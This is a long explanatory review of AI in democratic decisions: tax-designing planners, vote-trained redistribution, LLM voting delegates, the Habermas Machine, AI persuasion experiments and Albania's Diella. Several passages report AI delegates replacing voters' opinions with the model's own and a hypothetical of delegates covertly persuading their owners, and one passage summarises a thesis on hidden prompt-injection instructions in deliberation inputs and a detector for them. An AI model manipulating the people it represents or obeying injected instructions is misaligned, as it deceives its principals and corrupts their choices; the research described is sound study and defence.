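An earlier paper, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), also used an AI to redistribute money, but nobody voted. In its simulated economy, four or ten artificial agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Some earn more than others from each house. The agents learn to maximise their own well-being, which rises with income and falls with work. An AI planner sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and divides the revenue equally among the agents.

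The researchers, not the taxpayers, chose the planner's goal. In some runs it was the agents' average well-being, with more weight on those who earned less. In others it was equality, on a scale from zero to one, multiplied by total income. Under the second formula, raising equality from 0.4 to 0.5 makes up for losing a fifth of total income.

The main baseline was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of income and how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. In a simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, the AI planner found almost the same rates. In the four-agent building economy, the planner beat the formula by 8% on weighted well-being and 12% on equality times income. With ten agents, the margins were 2% and 8.6%.

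One reason for the difference is that Saez's formula treats each person's response to taxes separately. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder's income made him buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the gatherers earned less even though they didn't pay the tax. The agents also learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others, and the planner had to allow for this.

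The choice of goal affected even the ranking of the older tax systems. Saez's rates always produced higher weighted well-being than a version of the American federal income tax, but often scored lower on equality multiplied by income. Zheng and colleagues list the designer's freedom to choose any goal as an advantage of their method, which it is if the designer is a legislature. They wrote that their results were "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

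Both systems searched for ways to reach a goal, but Koster and colleagues never told theirs how much lost income equality was worth. It found a balance by learning which rules players preferred. Learning from players' preferences also protected them against rules that no public would accept. The simulated workers in the original AI Economist could not vote on its tax rates. According to *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review partly by Koster's team, it set marginal rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% for people on lower incomes.

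Koster and colleagues still made some choices about ends. They decided that each player's vote should count equally and that the AI should maximise the number of votes, rather than look for a rule that the worst-off player, or the rich one, would also accept. They also chose the rival that the AI trained against. *HCMD-zero* (2022) removed the need to choose a rival. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a process that begins with a rule that divides the money at random. Players play two games under it and vote for the one they preferred. The AI uses their votes to design a slightly better rule, which a new group then plays under. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules that people had devised.

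Both approaches need a good model of people. *The AI Economist* (2020), the first version of the study, tested its taxes on real workers recruited online. The AI's taxes did about as well as Saez's at balancing equality and income, and better on weighted well-being.

### Work since 2025

These projects are several years old, and no government has adopted a tax or welfare rule from either. Researchers have since tried harder games and newer kinds of AI. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four players share a pool of 200 units that can run out. The AI divides units among the players, who decide how many to return, and whatever they return grows by 40%. An equal division usually emptied the pool because players returned too little. Giving players units in proportion to what they had returned kept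 more games going, but anyone who once returned nothing received nothing from then on, and no game lasted to the end with all four players still in it.

This time the AI's goal was to maximize the total amount the players took home, not their votes. In the first experiment, players earned about 150% more under its policy than under the best of the simple rules, with less inequality. The AI would cut off a player who returned nothing for a few rounds and then make a generous offer to bring him back in.

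The researchers could not fully explain this policy to players, so they wrote a simpler rule that imitated it. The rule mixes equal division with payment by returns. The weight on equal division is the fraction of the pool that is full, raised to the power 22, so it is about 10% for a pool of 180 units and 100% for a full pool. A retrained AI earned players more than this rule did, but the simple rule produced less inequality. Players clearly preferred the simple rule because they thought it was fairer and easier to understand, and they said they would rather play under it again.

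This is a small example of people preferring a rule that earns them less. The evidence is ambiguous because the researchers explained how the simple rule worked but told players only the AI's goal, which was to make everyone as much money as possible. The players may have been rejecting secrecy, or a bigger gap between winners and losers, rather than AI. But a government that adopted an opaque policy because of its results would be asking citizens to accept it on much the same terms.

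Other projects have replaced the players with language models. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave up to 100 simulated workers jobs, ages and opinions that roughly matched American census data. One was an entrepreneur who regarded high taxes as a punishment for success. Another language model proposed tax rates. The researchers report in the abstract that the model's taxes improved welfare relative to Saez's, but in their detailed results a carefully tuned version of Saez's rates did better. It raised the welfare score by 114% over the actual American schedule, compared with 93% for the model's rates. These figures are weak evidence about real Americans. One version of the simulation halves a worker's well-being if taxes are one bracket away from what suits him, so much of the gain could come from matching opinions that the researchers had written.

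In another version the workers elect a new planner every year. With three workers, two of them kept electing each other and set taxes that left the third about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, leadership changed almost every year, and welfare jumped under good planners and drifted under bad ones. Karten and colleagues see the first result as a case of majority tyranny that nobody programmed. The result also shows that votes alone don't protect a minority, which is a problem for an AI designed to maximise votes. Koster and colleagues admit that their method has this weakness and suggest building in protections for minorities, as constitutions do.

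In *Internal vs. External* (2026), language models write the rules of a sharing game for themselves. After discussion, one group wrote something like a welfare law, which required players to give between 1% and 10% of their wealth each round and sent money to the poorest quarter when inequality passed a threshold. A process that mutated and selected rules without discussion produced blunt commands to contribute ten units and punish a target. The discussed rules sounded more like politics, but they were written as if somebody else would enforce them.

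*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studied shared pools again, this time in simulated networks, and found that rules that adapted to the state of the pool did better than fixed ones. As in the 2025 experiment, the researchers used the AI's policy to extract simpler rules that people could inspect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the AI Economist's advantage depends on the welfare function the researchers chose, and on taxpayers responding only in ways the model includes. Real taxpayers could also emigrate or vote for another party.

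### What the votes prove

The players in the 2022 experiment were better placed to judge than most voters in a referendum. They had played ten rounds under each rule, and a bad choice would have cost them money in the final rounds. Their votes are good evidence that the AI found a rule that people in that situation liked. However, the players could earn at most £8 for about half an hour, and they all lived in Britain or the United States. Nobody had earned the ten coins, so the rich player could not complain that the rule took what he had worked for.

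The votes are weaker evidence that the players authored the rule. Players could not propose or argue for a third option. The researchers had fixed the AI's rule before these players arrived, and earlier players' choices had shaped it. In the terms used for the simulated oracle, the rule corresponded to what most players wanted, but they had influence only over which of two finished rules they would play for four more rounds. If the rule had later turned out badly, they would have had nobody to question or remove. Tacchetti and colleagues accept much of this criticism, writing that training an AI on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy" because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership.

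Rousseau's general will concerns the common good, but players in the earlier games mostly voted according to their own payments, so the AI learned to satisfy many private interests at once. That is an achievement, and real elections often do no better, but real voters can at least try to persuade people who would benefit from a tax that it is unjust.

If an AI learned from votes in a real country, people might also vote differently because they knew it was learning. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants could try to sway the final rule. For example, rich taxpayers might work less for a year after any increase in their taxes, so that the AI would learn to expect large losses from taxing them.

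Koster and colleagues want AI to help develop policies and elected representatives to remain responsible for carrying them out. They don't claim that their players governed themselves, and they write that their results don't support "AI government", in which machines make policy without human intervention. The AI's role is then close to that of Rousseau's drafter, who may write the laws but may not enact them. A parliament could debate the AI's rule, amend the penalty for giving less than half, and answer for the result at the next election. The rule would then be the parliament's own, much as a tax bill is when an official has drafted it.

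### What people say they would accept

Koster and colleagues did not tell the players in their 2022 study that an AI had designed one of the rules, and they concede that some players might have preferred a human designer if they had known. Researchers have asked about this preference more directly in surveys.

Researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about cutting the number of national MPs and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data, according to NBC Washington. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. About 75% of Chinese respondents supported the idea, while 60% of Americans opposed it. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that opposition reached 69% in Britain, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany. Support was higher among younger Europeans, with more than 60%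 of those aged 25 to 34 in favour (The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI*).

The question combines two proposals, so someone who simply wants fewer politicians could say yes, but headlines presented the result as a wish to replace politicians. The question also leaves out details voters would most need, such as who would program the AI, whether it would vote on everything and who could remove it. With about 250 people in each country, chance alone could move a national result by around six points either way, so the German figure is compatible with an even split.

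Two years earlier, the same university had found that one in four Europeans would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country (IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*). The two results don't show that support doubled by 2021, because the earlier question was about who should make the decisions, and the later one was about giving AI some seats in a parliament where humans would presumably still have most of the votes.

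IE's researchers mostly saw the results as a judgement on politicians. In 2019 Diego Rubio, who directed the centre that ran the survey, linked them to growing mistrust of governments and said they challenged "the very notion of popular sovereignty", as TechCentral reports. In 2021 his colleague Oscar Jonsson pointed to a decades-long decline in belief in democracy, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). If they are right, many respondents were comparing an imaginary AI that makes no mistakes with real politicians whose mistakes they remember.

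Experiments can separate these reactions better, because different people judge different versions of the same decision. For *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich had 572 participants read about decisions made by EU politicians alone, by an AI alone, or by politicians and an AI together. Participants rated three kinds of perceived legitimacy, based on how far citizens could take part, the quality of the decision process, and the quality of the results. They thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. On process and results, they rated politicians working with an AI about as highly as politicians alone. They tended to see an AI deciding alone as illegitimate.

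The finding fits the distinction between advice and authority better than the 51% figure does. People seemed willing to let an AI help, although its help did not improve their view of the decisions, and they objected when it took over. However, the participants were judging a description, and the AI systems most people have used since then are far more capable than those of 2020.

A newer experiment, *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), tests what makes people accept a decision they dislike. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent. The researchers showed 181 people recruited online proposals such as raising the American federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. Some could explore a display of other people's predicted positions, with recordings of those people describing their own lives. An AI had collected the recordings in interviews and made the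 predictions. Everyone saw decisions that went against their stated views. People who used the display trusted the process more, understood others better and rated the decisions as more legitimate, but they weren't consistently more willing to engage with people they disagreed with.

### Acceptance and legitimacy

Results like these matter a great deal for stability. A government that raises taxes needs most of the people who opposed the increase to pay anyway. They usually will if they think the procedure was fair, and they will try to win the next election. But if they think a machine with no right to rule has robbed them, more will evade the tax, and the government will have to spend more on inspectors and prosecutions. An instrumentalist should count these effects, as Lippert-Rasmussen does for weighted votes, so an AI with a better tax plan could still govern worse than parliament.

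Acceptance doesn't make a government legitimate. Many white voters in the American South accepted literacy tests, but that didn't justify them to the Black citizens the tests excluded. Similarly, a 51% majority for seating an AI in parliament would not by itself give the other 49% a reason to obey the AI. Estlund would ask whether any of them had a reasonable objection, which a poll cannot determine.

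In the 2026 experiment, the display raised perceived legitimacy without giving anyone more power over the outcome. That may be good, since people who understand their opponents can have better reasons to accept losing to them. But a government could use the same methods to make people content with decisions they had no part in, and it would get equally good survey results.

A procedure can be legitimate even if people reject it. On Estlund's account, someone who wrongly refuses to accept a fair jury system is still bound by its verdicts. If people dislike an AI's role in drafting a law only because they falsely believe that it wrote the whole law in secret, the remedy may be to correct that belief.

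As Rousseau saw, acceptance has more moral weight when people are free to refuse. A survey respondent who says yes to an AI in parliament gives up nothing and can't change anything. If a country adopted an AI-designed tax rule and let its citizens vote every year on whether to keep it, the votes would be better evidence of consent than a survey, because enough people voting no would end the rule.

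## Software that votes or drafts on citizens' behalf

A yearly vote on every AI-designed rule would show whether citizens consent to it, but few people have time to study hundreds of rules. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy, in which each citizen would have a software delegate that learns her political views and votes on bills as she would. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo explain in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) that elections make people choose between bundles of policies, so someone who likes one party's plans for schools and another's for taxes can't vote for both. A referendum lets her choose policy by policy, but she has to study each one. A delegate would study them for her, and because every citizen would have her own, no single AI would represent everybody.

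### Predicting how people would vote

Gudiño and colleagues tested the idea with data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In the experiment, 267 volunteers saw pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Jair Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred from each pair. They made 8,719 choices, about 33 each, out of 2,211 possible pairs. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, along with each person's age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same kinds of personal details.

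The best model got 77% of the choices right and most of the others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models beat a simple rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. The rule assumed that left-wing people always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. It gives no answer when both proposals come from the same candidate, but the models were still right 65% to 77% of the time in those cases.

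The models were more useful for estimating the views of the whole group. The researchers scored each proposal by how often people chose it over its rivals. Scores from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for about 30% of the variation in the full group's scores. Adding the models' predictions for some of the other participants raised this to about 75%. The full group was only 267 volunteers, so the study doesn't show that the models could estimate the views of Brazilians in general.

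All six models predicted left-wing participants' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices better than those of people without degrees. Some models often changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for use in augmented democracy.

Newer models have some of the same faults. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) reports a test in which two models were given the profiles of real American voters, including their ideology, and asked which presidential candidate each had chosen. Both models were correct for about 85% of 5,141 voters in the 2020 election. Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimate of the Democrats' overall share was off by only 3.1 percentage points, but its estimate was 10.6 points too low among men and 10.8 points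 too low among voters with no education beyond high school. Both models' estimates were about 14 points too high among Native Americans, although the sample included only 89 of them.

Asking the same question five times didn't help, because Claude gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of voters. An instruction not to under-represent the views of a voter's racial community doubled Claude's error for Native Americans. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut the largest gender error by 42% without reducing accuracy. Leaving out race made the results worse, since Claude then put the Democrats' share among Black voters 18.5 points too low. These results come from a choice between two famous candidates, and a vote on an obscure pensions bill would probably be harder to predict.

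Software that votes for people should represent them better when it has more information about them. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes software that votes for small investors, cites evidence that personal context makes predictions more accurate and less biased. It also reports that models given people's earlier votes on policy statements predicted their later votes well, and that the models' stated confidence matched how often they were right.

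### Right result, wrong votes

Suppose 1,000 citizens have software delegates that vote the way their owners want 75% of the time, and 600 of the citizens support a bill. The delegates then cast 250 votes against their owners' wishes, but the effect on the result depends on how those errors are split between the bill's supporters and opponents.

| Where the errors fall | Supporters' delegates voting yes | Opponents' delegates voting yes | Total yes votes | Result |
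|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers on each side | 475 of 600 | 125 of 400 | 600 | Passes |
| In proportion to each side's size | 450 of 600 | 100 of 400 | 550 | Passes |
| Mostly among supporters | 400 of 600 | 50 of 400 | 450 | Fails |

If the delegates miscast equal numbers of supporters' and opponents' votes, the total is exactly right, even though a quarter of the votes are wrong. If they instead have the same error rate for both groups, the bill's lead shrinks but it still passes. Close votes are riskier. With 510 supporters, delegates that were right 75% of the time for each group would cast 505 yes votes on average, and the bill would fail by chance about 37% of the time.

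In the case where the total is exactly right, 125 people who oppose the bill have still helped to pass it. Someone who cares only about results might accept the delegates anyway, as long as the totals are reliable. Random errors would affect all citizens about equally over the years, but the errors that Qi and colleagues found tend to fall on the same groups, so some citizens' delegates would repeatedly vote against their views.

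### Should a delegate use its own judgement?

The politician Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement, and betrays them if he gives it up for their opinions. Political theorists call a representative who follows his own judgement a trustee. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested software in this role in *From Delegates to Trustees*. They generated profiles of 100 imaginary Americans and had language models predict how each would vote on various policies. The models also scored how well a yes or a no would serve each person in the short and long term, and voted for the option with the higher weighted score.

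For example, suppose that for one voter, a yes to a fuel tax scores 40 in the short term and 70 in the long term, while a no scores 60 and 50. Yes wins by 62.5 to 52.5 if the long term gets three-quarters of the weight, but no wins by 57.5 to 47.5 if the short term does. The designer who chooses the weight therefore decides the vote, much as an official can decide whether a climate rule is adopted by choosing the discount rate.

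When the models predicted how people would vote, 59% of the profiles supported more immigration. When they voted for people's long-term interests, support rose to 92%. The models also favoured more immigration when asked for an opinion without reference to any voter. On policies where experts disagree, the share of votes matching the model's own position rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. The votes of Republican and poorer profiles changed the most. On questions where experts agree, such as cutting carbon emissions, the votes moved towards the experts' view.

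The voters were imaginary, so no one could ask them whether a model had judged their interests well. But the immigration result suggests that a software trustee could replace voters' opinions with its own while its maker described it as serving those voters.

### The Habermas Machine

Software can also draft a statement for a group to accept or reject. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler and colleagues at DeepMind, describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The experiment used a system named the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in Britain discussed divisive questions about Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage, climate change and childcare.

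Each participant first wrote down an opinion. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rate them, and chose one based on those predictions. The members criticised the statement in writing, and the system revised it. For comparison, human mediators also wrote statements based on the groups' opinions.

The 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to the human mediators' about 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The system gave weight to dissenting views as well as the majority's. Members' opinions moved closer together after the discussion, but not when people merely read each other's opinions. The preference was modest, and the convergence doesn't show that the groups reached better conclusions. The system was a kind of delegate because it predicted members' ratings, but the members saw the results and could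 object.

Most of the work since then has been proposals and tests of possible weaknesses. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that relatively little research has measured how well such systems work. In his doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), Gudiño-Rosero used data from a 2023 British experiment to simulate attacks on this kind of discussion. In these attacks, participants hid instructions to the AI in their written opinions to amplify one view or suppress another. He also developed a defence that detects such instructions. In another chapter, he built software versions of Swiss members of parliament from their records and had them write joint statements for their parties.

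Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that governments should not treat AI-written statements of what the public wants as binding, because a public has no single will that exists before someone chooses a way of measuring it. A poll, a referendum and an AI summary can give different but reasonable pictures of what the public wants. They compare a good summary to a compass, which helps people decide where to go but does not fix the route. They worry that officials will treat the summary as the decision, or use it to justify something they have already decided. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, makes the related point that AI should support the human relationships involved in deliberation.

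### When does a law belong to its citizens?

Perfectly accurate delegates would pass the same laws as a referendum in which everyone voted, but it isn't clear that citizens would have influenced those laws. The models in the Brazilian study predicted people's choices without having seen any choices those people had made. Suppose a left-wing teacher becomes convinced that the state should sell its oil company, and nothing else about her changes. A delegate that goes by her age, education and political leaning would keep voting against the sale, so her new opinion would have no influence. A delegate that learned from her own answers would give her some influence, but only if she told it she had changed her mind.

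The philosophers Adam Lovett and Jake Zuehl argue in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* that influence matters because self-government is a way of being the author of your own life. It is better to choose your partner than to get one by lottery, even if you would have liked the lottery's choice. Critics such as the philosopher Niko Kolodny object that nobody has this kind of control in politics. You decide whom to marry, but you only have a say in your country's laws. Lovett and Zuehl reply that people can also be joint authors of something, as the members of a jazz quartet are of their music.

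Joint authorship requires a joint intention, which on their account has three parts. Suppose two people want to paint a house blue. Each aims for them to paint it together. Each plans to do part of the work, and the plans fit together. Each is also ready to do that part, but only if the other will do theirs.

The joint intention also has to cause the result in the normal way. If somebody else secretly arranged for the couple's wishes always to come true, the blue house might not be their work. The intentions have to be authentic, and intentions produced by manipulation are not. People also need a reasonable range of options. Soldiers who wanted to liberate France did not choose that campaign together, because they could not have agreed among themselves to invade Belgium instead.

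Lovett and Zuehl apply this account to the creation of Social Security, the American pension system. In their example, many voters in 1932 wanted to create it together, planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt, and were willing to do so if enough others might. If their votes led to the 1935 law, they were its joint authors. Those who voted the other way were not, and Lovett and Zuehl accept that losers enjoy less self-government than winners. But losers can still be joint authors of older laws and of things that nearly everyone supports. For example, two people who disagree about whether Britain's health service should get £190 billion or £200 billion may both be joint authors of the service itself. This answer is more modest than Rousseau's, which was that the losers are free because the others force them to follow the general will.

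Lovett and Zuehl argue that a vote can help to cause a result without being decisive, in reply to the familiar objection that one vote among 300 million decides nothing. When a brick breaks a window, each of its atoms contributes, though the window would have broken even if any one of them had been missing. They also argue that a person's authorship depends on how much the joint intention achieved, not on her share of the influence, and that an intention usually achieves more when millions of people share it. A citizen must contribute something, but a small contribution is enough. This argument shows how a voter can be one of a law's authors. It is less clear how much that should matter to her, since staying at home would make almost no difference in a country of 300 million.

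They also conclude that Mill's scheme of extra votes is compatible with joint authorship, since people with unequal votes can still form and carry out joint intentions. On their view, the scheme is wrong because it violates equality.

### Delegates that consult and delegates that don't

Suppose a city is voting on a charge for driving into its centre, and Nadia's delegate votes yes without telling her. If she has never heard of the charge, she can't be aiming to introduce it together with other people. Her only plan was to sign up for a delegate. She also can't respond to what others are doing, for example by supporting the charge only if enough people would support better buses too. The delegates might coordinate with each other, but Nadia would have no part in that. Her recorded opinions helped cause the vote, so she had some influence, but her position is much like that of the couple whose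 wishes a stranger secretly fulfils.

A defender of delegates could reply that Nadia shares a broader aim with other citizens, such as cleaner air, and leaves the details to software as Roosevelt's voters left them to Congress. Lovett and Zuehl accept that voters can author laws through representatives, either by choosing people who share their views or by removing those who don't. Nadia could do the same if she knew what she wanted, could find out how her delegate had voted, and could replace it.

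Now suppose that a week before the vote Nadia gets a message with her delegate's planned vote and the reasons for it, and she can change the vote. If she reads the message, agrees and lets the vote stand, she can satisfy all three parts of a joint intention. She wants her vote and other people's to pass the charge, she plans to leave her vote as it is, and she can change it if support for better buses collapses. Her approval helps cause the result in the normal way.

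If Nadia never opens the messages, she is like the members of a community Lovett and Zuehl describe, who let their elders decide everything but could easily remove them. The members are authors of the arrangement but not of the elders' particular decisions. Nadia would similarly be an author of the city's use of delegates but not of the charge. She is an author of each law only if she uses her ability to overrule her delegate or makes an informed decision not to. Switching off her own delegate would also do little to stop a bad system. Thousands of citizens would have to be able to find each other and switch off their delegates together, or they would be like the soldiers who could not choose Belgium.

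Delegates could reduce the work by flagging votes on which their confidence is low. Suppose Nadia's delegate is right 75% of the time overall and votes on 40 bills a year, with 95% confidence on 20 of them and 55% on the other 20. If those confidence levels are accurate, it will make about one mistake on the first group and nine on the second. If she decides the 20 low-confidence bills herself, the delegate's mistakes fall from about ten to one. But she would have to study 20 bills, and the more she left to the delegate, the less practice she would get. The delegates would also hold detailed records of citizens' political opinions, which a government could use to monitor them.

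A citizen can also ask software for advice and then vote herself. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) tested this by having a language model recommend German parties to survey respondents. For just under 70% of them, it recommended the same party as a model built by experts. For a slim majority, it suggested a party closer to their views than the one they supported. But it seemed to recommend the far-right AfD too often and smaller parties such as Die Linke too rarely. The voters keep their influence, but if millions of them followed such advice, the bias could affect an election.

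### Voters who know little and follow their parties

Even citizens who cast every vote themselves may not have authored the result. In an earlier paper, *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens* (2020), Lovett discusses evidence that voters are ignorant, reason badly about politics and take their opinions from politicians. In 1954, for example, fewer than half of Americans could name one branch of their government. In one experiment, people who could choose which arguments about gun control to read mostly chose those on their own side, and ended up with more extreme views.

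The most striking example is the 2000 presidential election. Before the first televised debate, about 70% of Americans favoured letting people invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. George W. Bush supported the idea in the debate and Al Gore opposed it. Almost all of Gore's strongest supporters who learned his position then adopted it, and many of Bush's supporters who had opposed the idea came to support it. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz examined nine other cases and found clear evidence in seven that politicians were shaping the public's views.

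Lovett argues that voters can fall short of authorship in two ways. Those who don't know what their choices will lead to can't direct the result, and those who get their opinions from politicians lack the necessary independence. Brennan objects to ignorant voters because they may choose bad laws. Lovett's objection would hold even if competent politicians made sure the laws were good, because citizens would still not be governing themselves.

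Delegates might help with ignorance but not with dependence on politicians. A delegate that copied a Gore supporter's opinions a month before the debate would probably have voted for the investment plan, while one that copied them a month later would have voted against it. It isn't obvious which vote would have been more her own. She may have followed Gore out of loyalty, or his argument may have shown her a risk she hadn't noticed. An accurate prediction of her vote can't show which of these happened, because it would be the same in either case.

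Lovett and Zuehl don't conclude that a country may take the vote away from people whose wishes are not fully their own. They think parents may owe adult children with such wishes the freedom to make their own decisions, and that the same may be true of citizens. So a person could have a claim to take part in governing even if she gets little of the value of authorship from it.

### When the delegate can persuade

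A delegate could talk to its owner every day, whereas politicians had to change voters' minds through speeches and television. In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems were more persuasive than every group of people they competed against. The research covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

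AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and by 5.6 points more than the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. It shifted them by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Coaching based on the AI's conversations narrowed the gap only slightly. Among people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

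Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. This is somewhat reassuring, since giving people information is usually a respectable way to change their minds and could help with the ignorance that worries Lovett. But checkable claims can be false, and a person who receives hundreds of words for one side in each reply can't easily think of what the other side would say, so she might become better informed but less independent.

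Suppose that 450 of a city's 1,000 voters support the driving charge and 550 oppose it. Before the vote, every delegate consults its owner, and the company that makes the delegates has set them to argue for the charge. If they converted 48% of the opponents and lost no supporters, 714 voters would support it. The charge would then pass with 71% of the vote, even if every delegate reported its owner's opinion accurately. This is an extreme case, because the experiment measured opinions straight after one conversation, and in a real campaign other people would argue against the charge. The human persuaders also changed many minds, and people don't think a law stops being their own because campaigners argued for it.

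Nadia expects a campaigner to argue for one side, but she expects her delegate to represent her. If the company hides its aim, changing her opinion comes close to the manipulation that Lovett and Zuehl exclude. If the delegate openly gives her arguments for both sides, and she can look for others elsewhere, she may be a better author of the result than she would be without it. Her right to overrule the delegate protects her much less when the aim is hidden, because she now agrees with its vote.

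Gudiño and colleagues hope that competition between AI companies will limit such manipulation, because people could switch providers. But Nadia has no reason to switch if she is satisfied with her new opinion. A city could test for the problem by giving delegates to a random group of citizens and comparing their opinions a year later with those of citizens without delegates. If the owners' opinions had moved towards the answers the model gives without information about a voter, that would be evidence that the delegates were influencing them. The delegates' accuracy would not reveal this influence, because accuracy would improve as people came to agree with the software.

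## Diella, Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella, after the Albanian word for sun, would join his government as a minister and decide who wins public contracts. Rama's Socialist Party had won its fourth election in a row that May. Albania was negotiating to join the European Union, whose annual reports on the country regularly criticise corruption in public contracts. Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025) quotes Rama's promise that Diella would take all decisions on tenders, in which firms bid for government work, and make them "100-percent corruption-free".

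Political theorists use the term "algocracy" for rule in which algorithms or AI systems make the binding decisions. Rama's version covered only the means of carrying out political decisions. For example, a town would still decide whether to build a school, but the system would choose the builder.

### From chatbot to minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for certificates and other state documents. The National Agency for the Information Society, known as AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and still runs it. The agency reports directly to the prime minister. Users saw an animated woman in traditional dress, with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. The government's website, quoted in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, reported 972,000 interactions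 by September 2025 and 36,000 documents with the system's digital stamp.

Two presidential decrees gave Rama's announcement legal form. President Bajram Begaj reappointed Rama as prime minister on 12 September and appointed the cabinet on 15 September. Both decrees also made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister of artificial intelligence, "Diella", but they did not appoint Diella the way they appointed Rama and his human ministers.

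Parliament approved the government on 18 September. During the session the government played a recorded video in which the avatar promised decisions free of favouritism and bribery. Opposition deputies were furious. The script's reply to people who thought a minister had to be human was that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Rama was less careful to present the system as independent. At a conference in Berlin that October he joked, "She is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father" (Tirana Times, 2026, *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use*).

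### What the system has decided

There is no public evidence that Diella has awarded any contracts. In September 2026 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, an organisation of journalists, concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, who heads Albania's procurement agency, told the network that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Vanguardia's *Diella, la primera ‘ministra’ en Albania de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports the network's conclusion and Kashta's comments, and adds that Diella has no staff, building or budget of its own and that the government never named a person legally responsible for its decisions.

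Rama has since said that the specifications run to 450 pages, the World Bank has approved them, and his officials are ready to start building the system, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*. The German broadcaster DW describes Diella as still technically a chatbot.

In a video that the government showed in November 2026, Diella's avatar claimed more than three million interactions and 160,000 stamped documents since January 2025. A new version of the chatbot lets people ask for a document in ordinary language and handles about 20,000 interactions a day. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that the script described the reform of public procurement as a task still ahead. The service may save people a lot of time, but issuing a certificate to someone who is entitled to it involves hardly any judgement.

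Diella's planned role in procurement has also shrunk. Rama now says that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella will manage a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer have to gather papers for every bid (Albeu, *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve*). If AI does no more than this, officials will still award the contracts.

Risk analysis could be useful, but only if somebody acts on it. Suppose officials run 10,000 tenders a year and 500 of them are rigged. A good system might flag 80% of the rigged tenders and wrongly flag 10% of the honest ones, giving 400 correct warnings and 950 false ones, so about 30% of the warnings would be right. Investigators would have to look into all 1,350 to find out which, and a corrupt official who received the warnings could dismiss the correct ones as false alarms.

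Nobody has published a measurement of Diella's effect on procurement. Telegrafi's *Rama* lists the government's favorable figures on competition. Albanian tenders attract 3.7 bidders on average, compared with 3.2 in the European Union, and 23.3% of Albanian contracts have only one bidder, compared with 32.3% in the EU. Rama did not attribute these figures to Diella, and could not plausibly have done so, because the procurement system had not been built. The figures are also a weak test of corruption, because a firm that has bribed an official can ask friendly firms to submit losing bids, which raises the average number of bidders.

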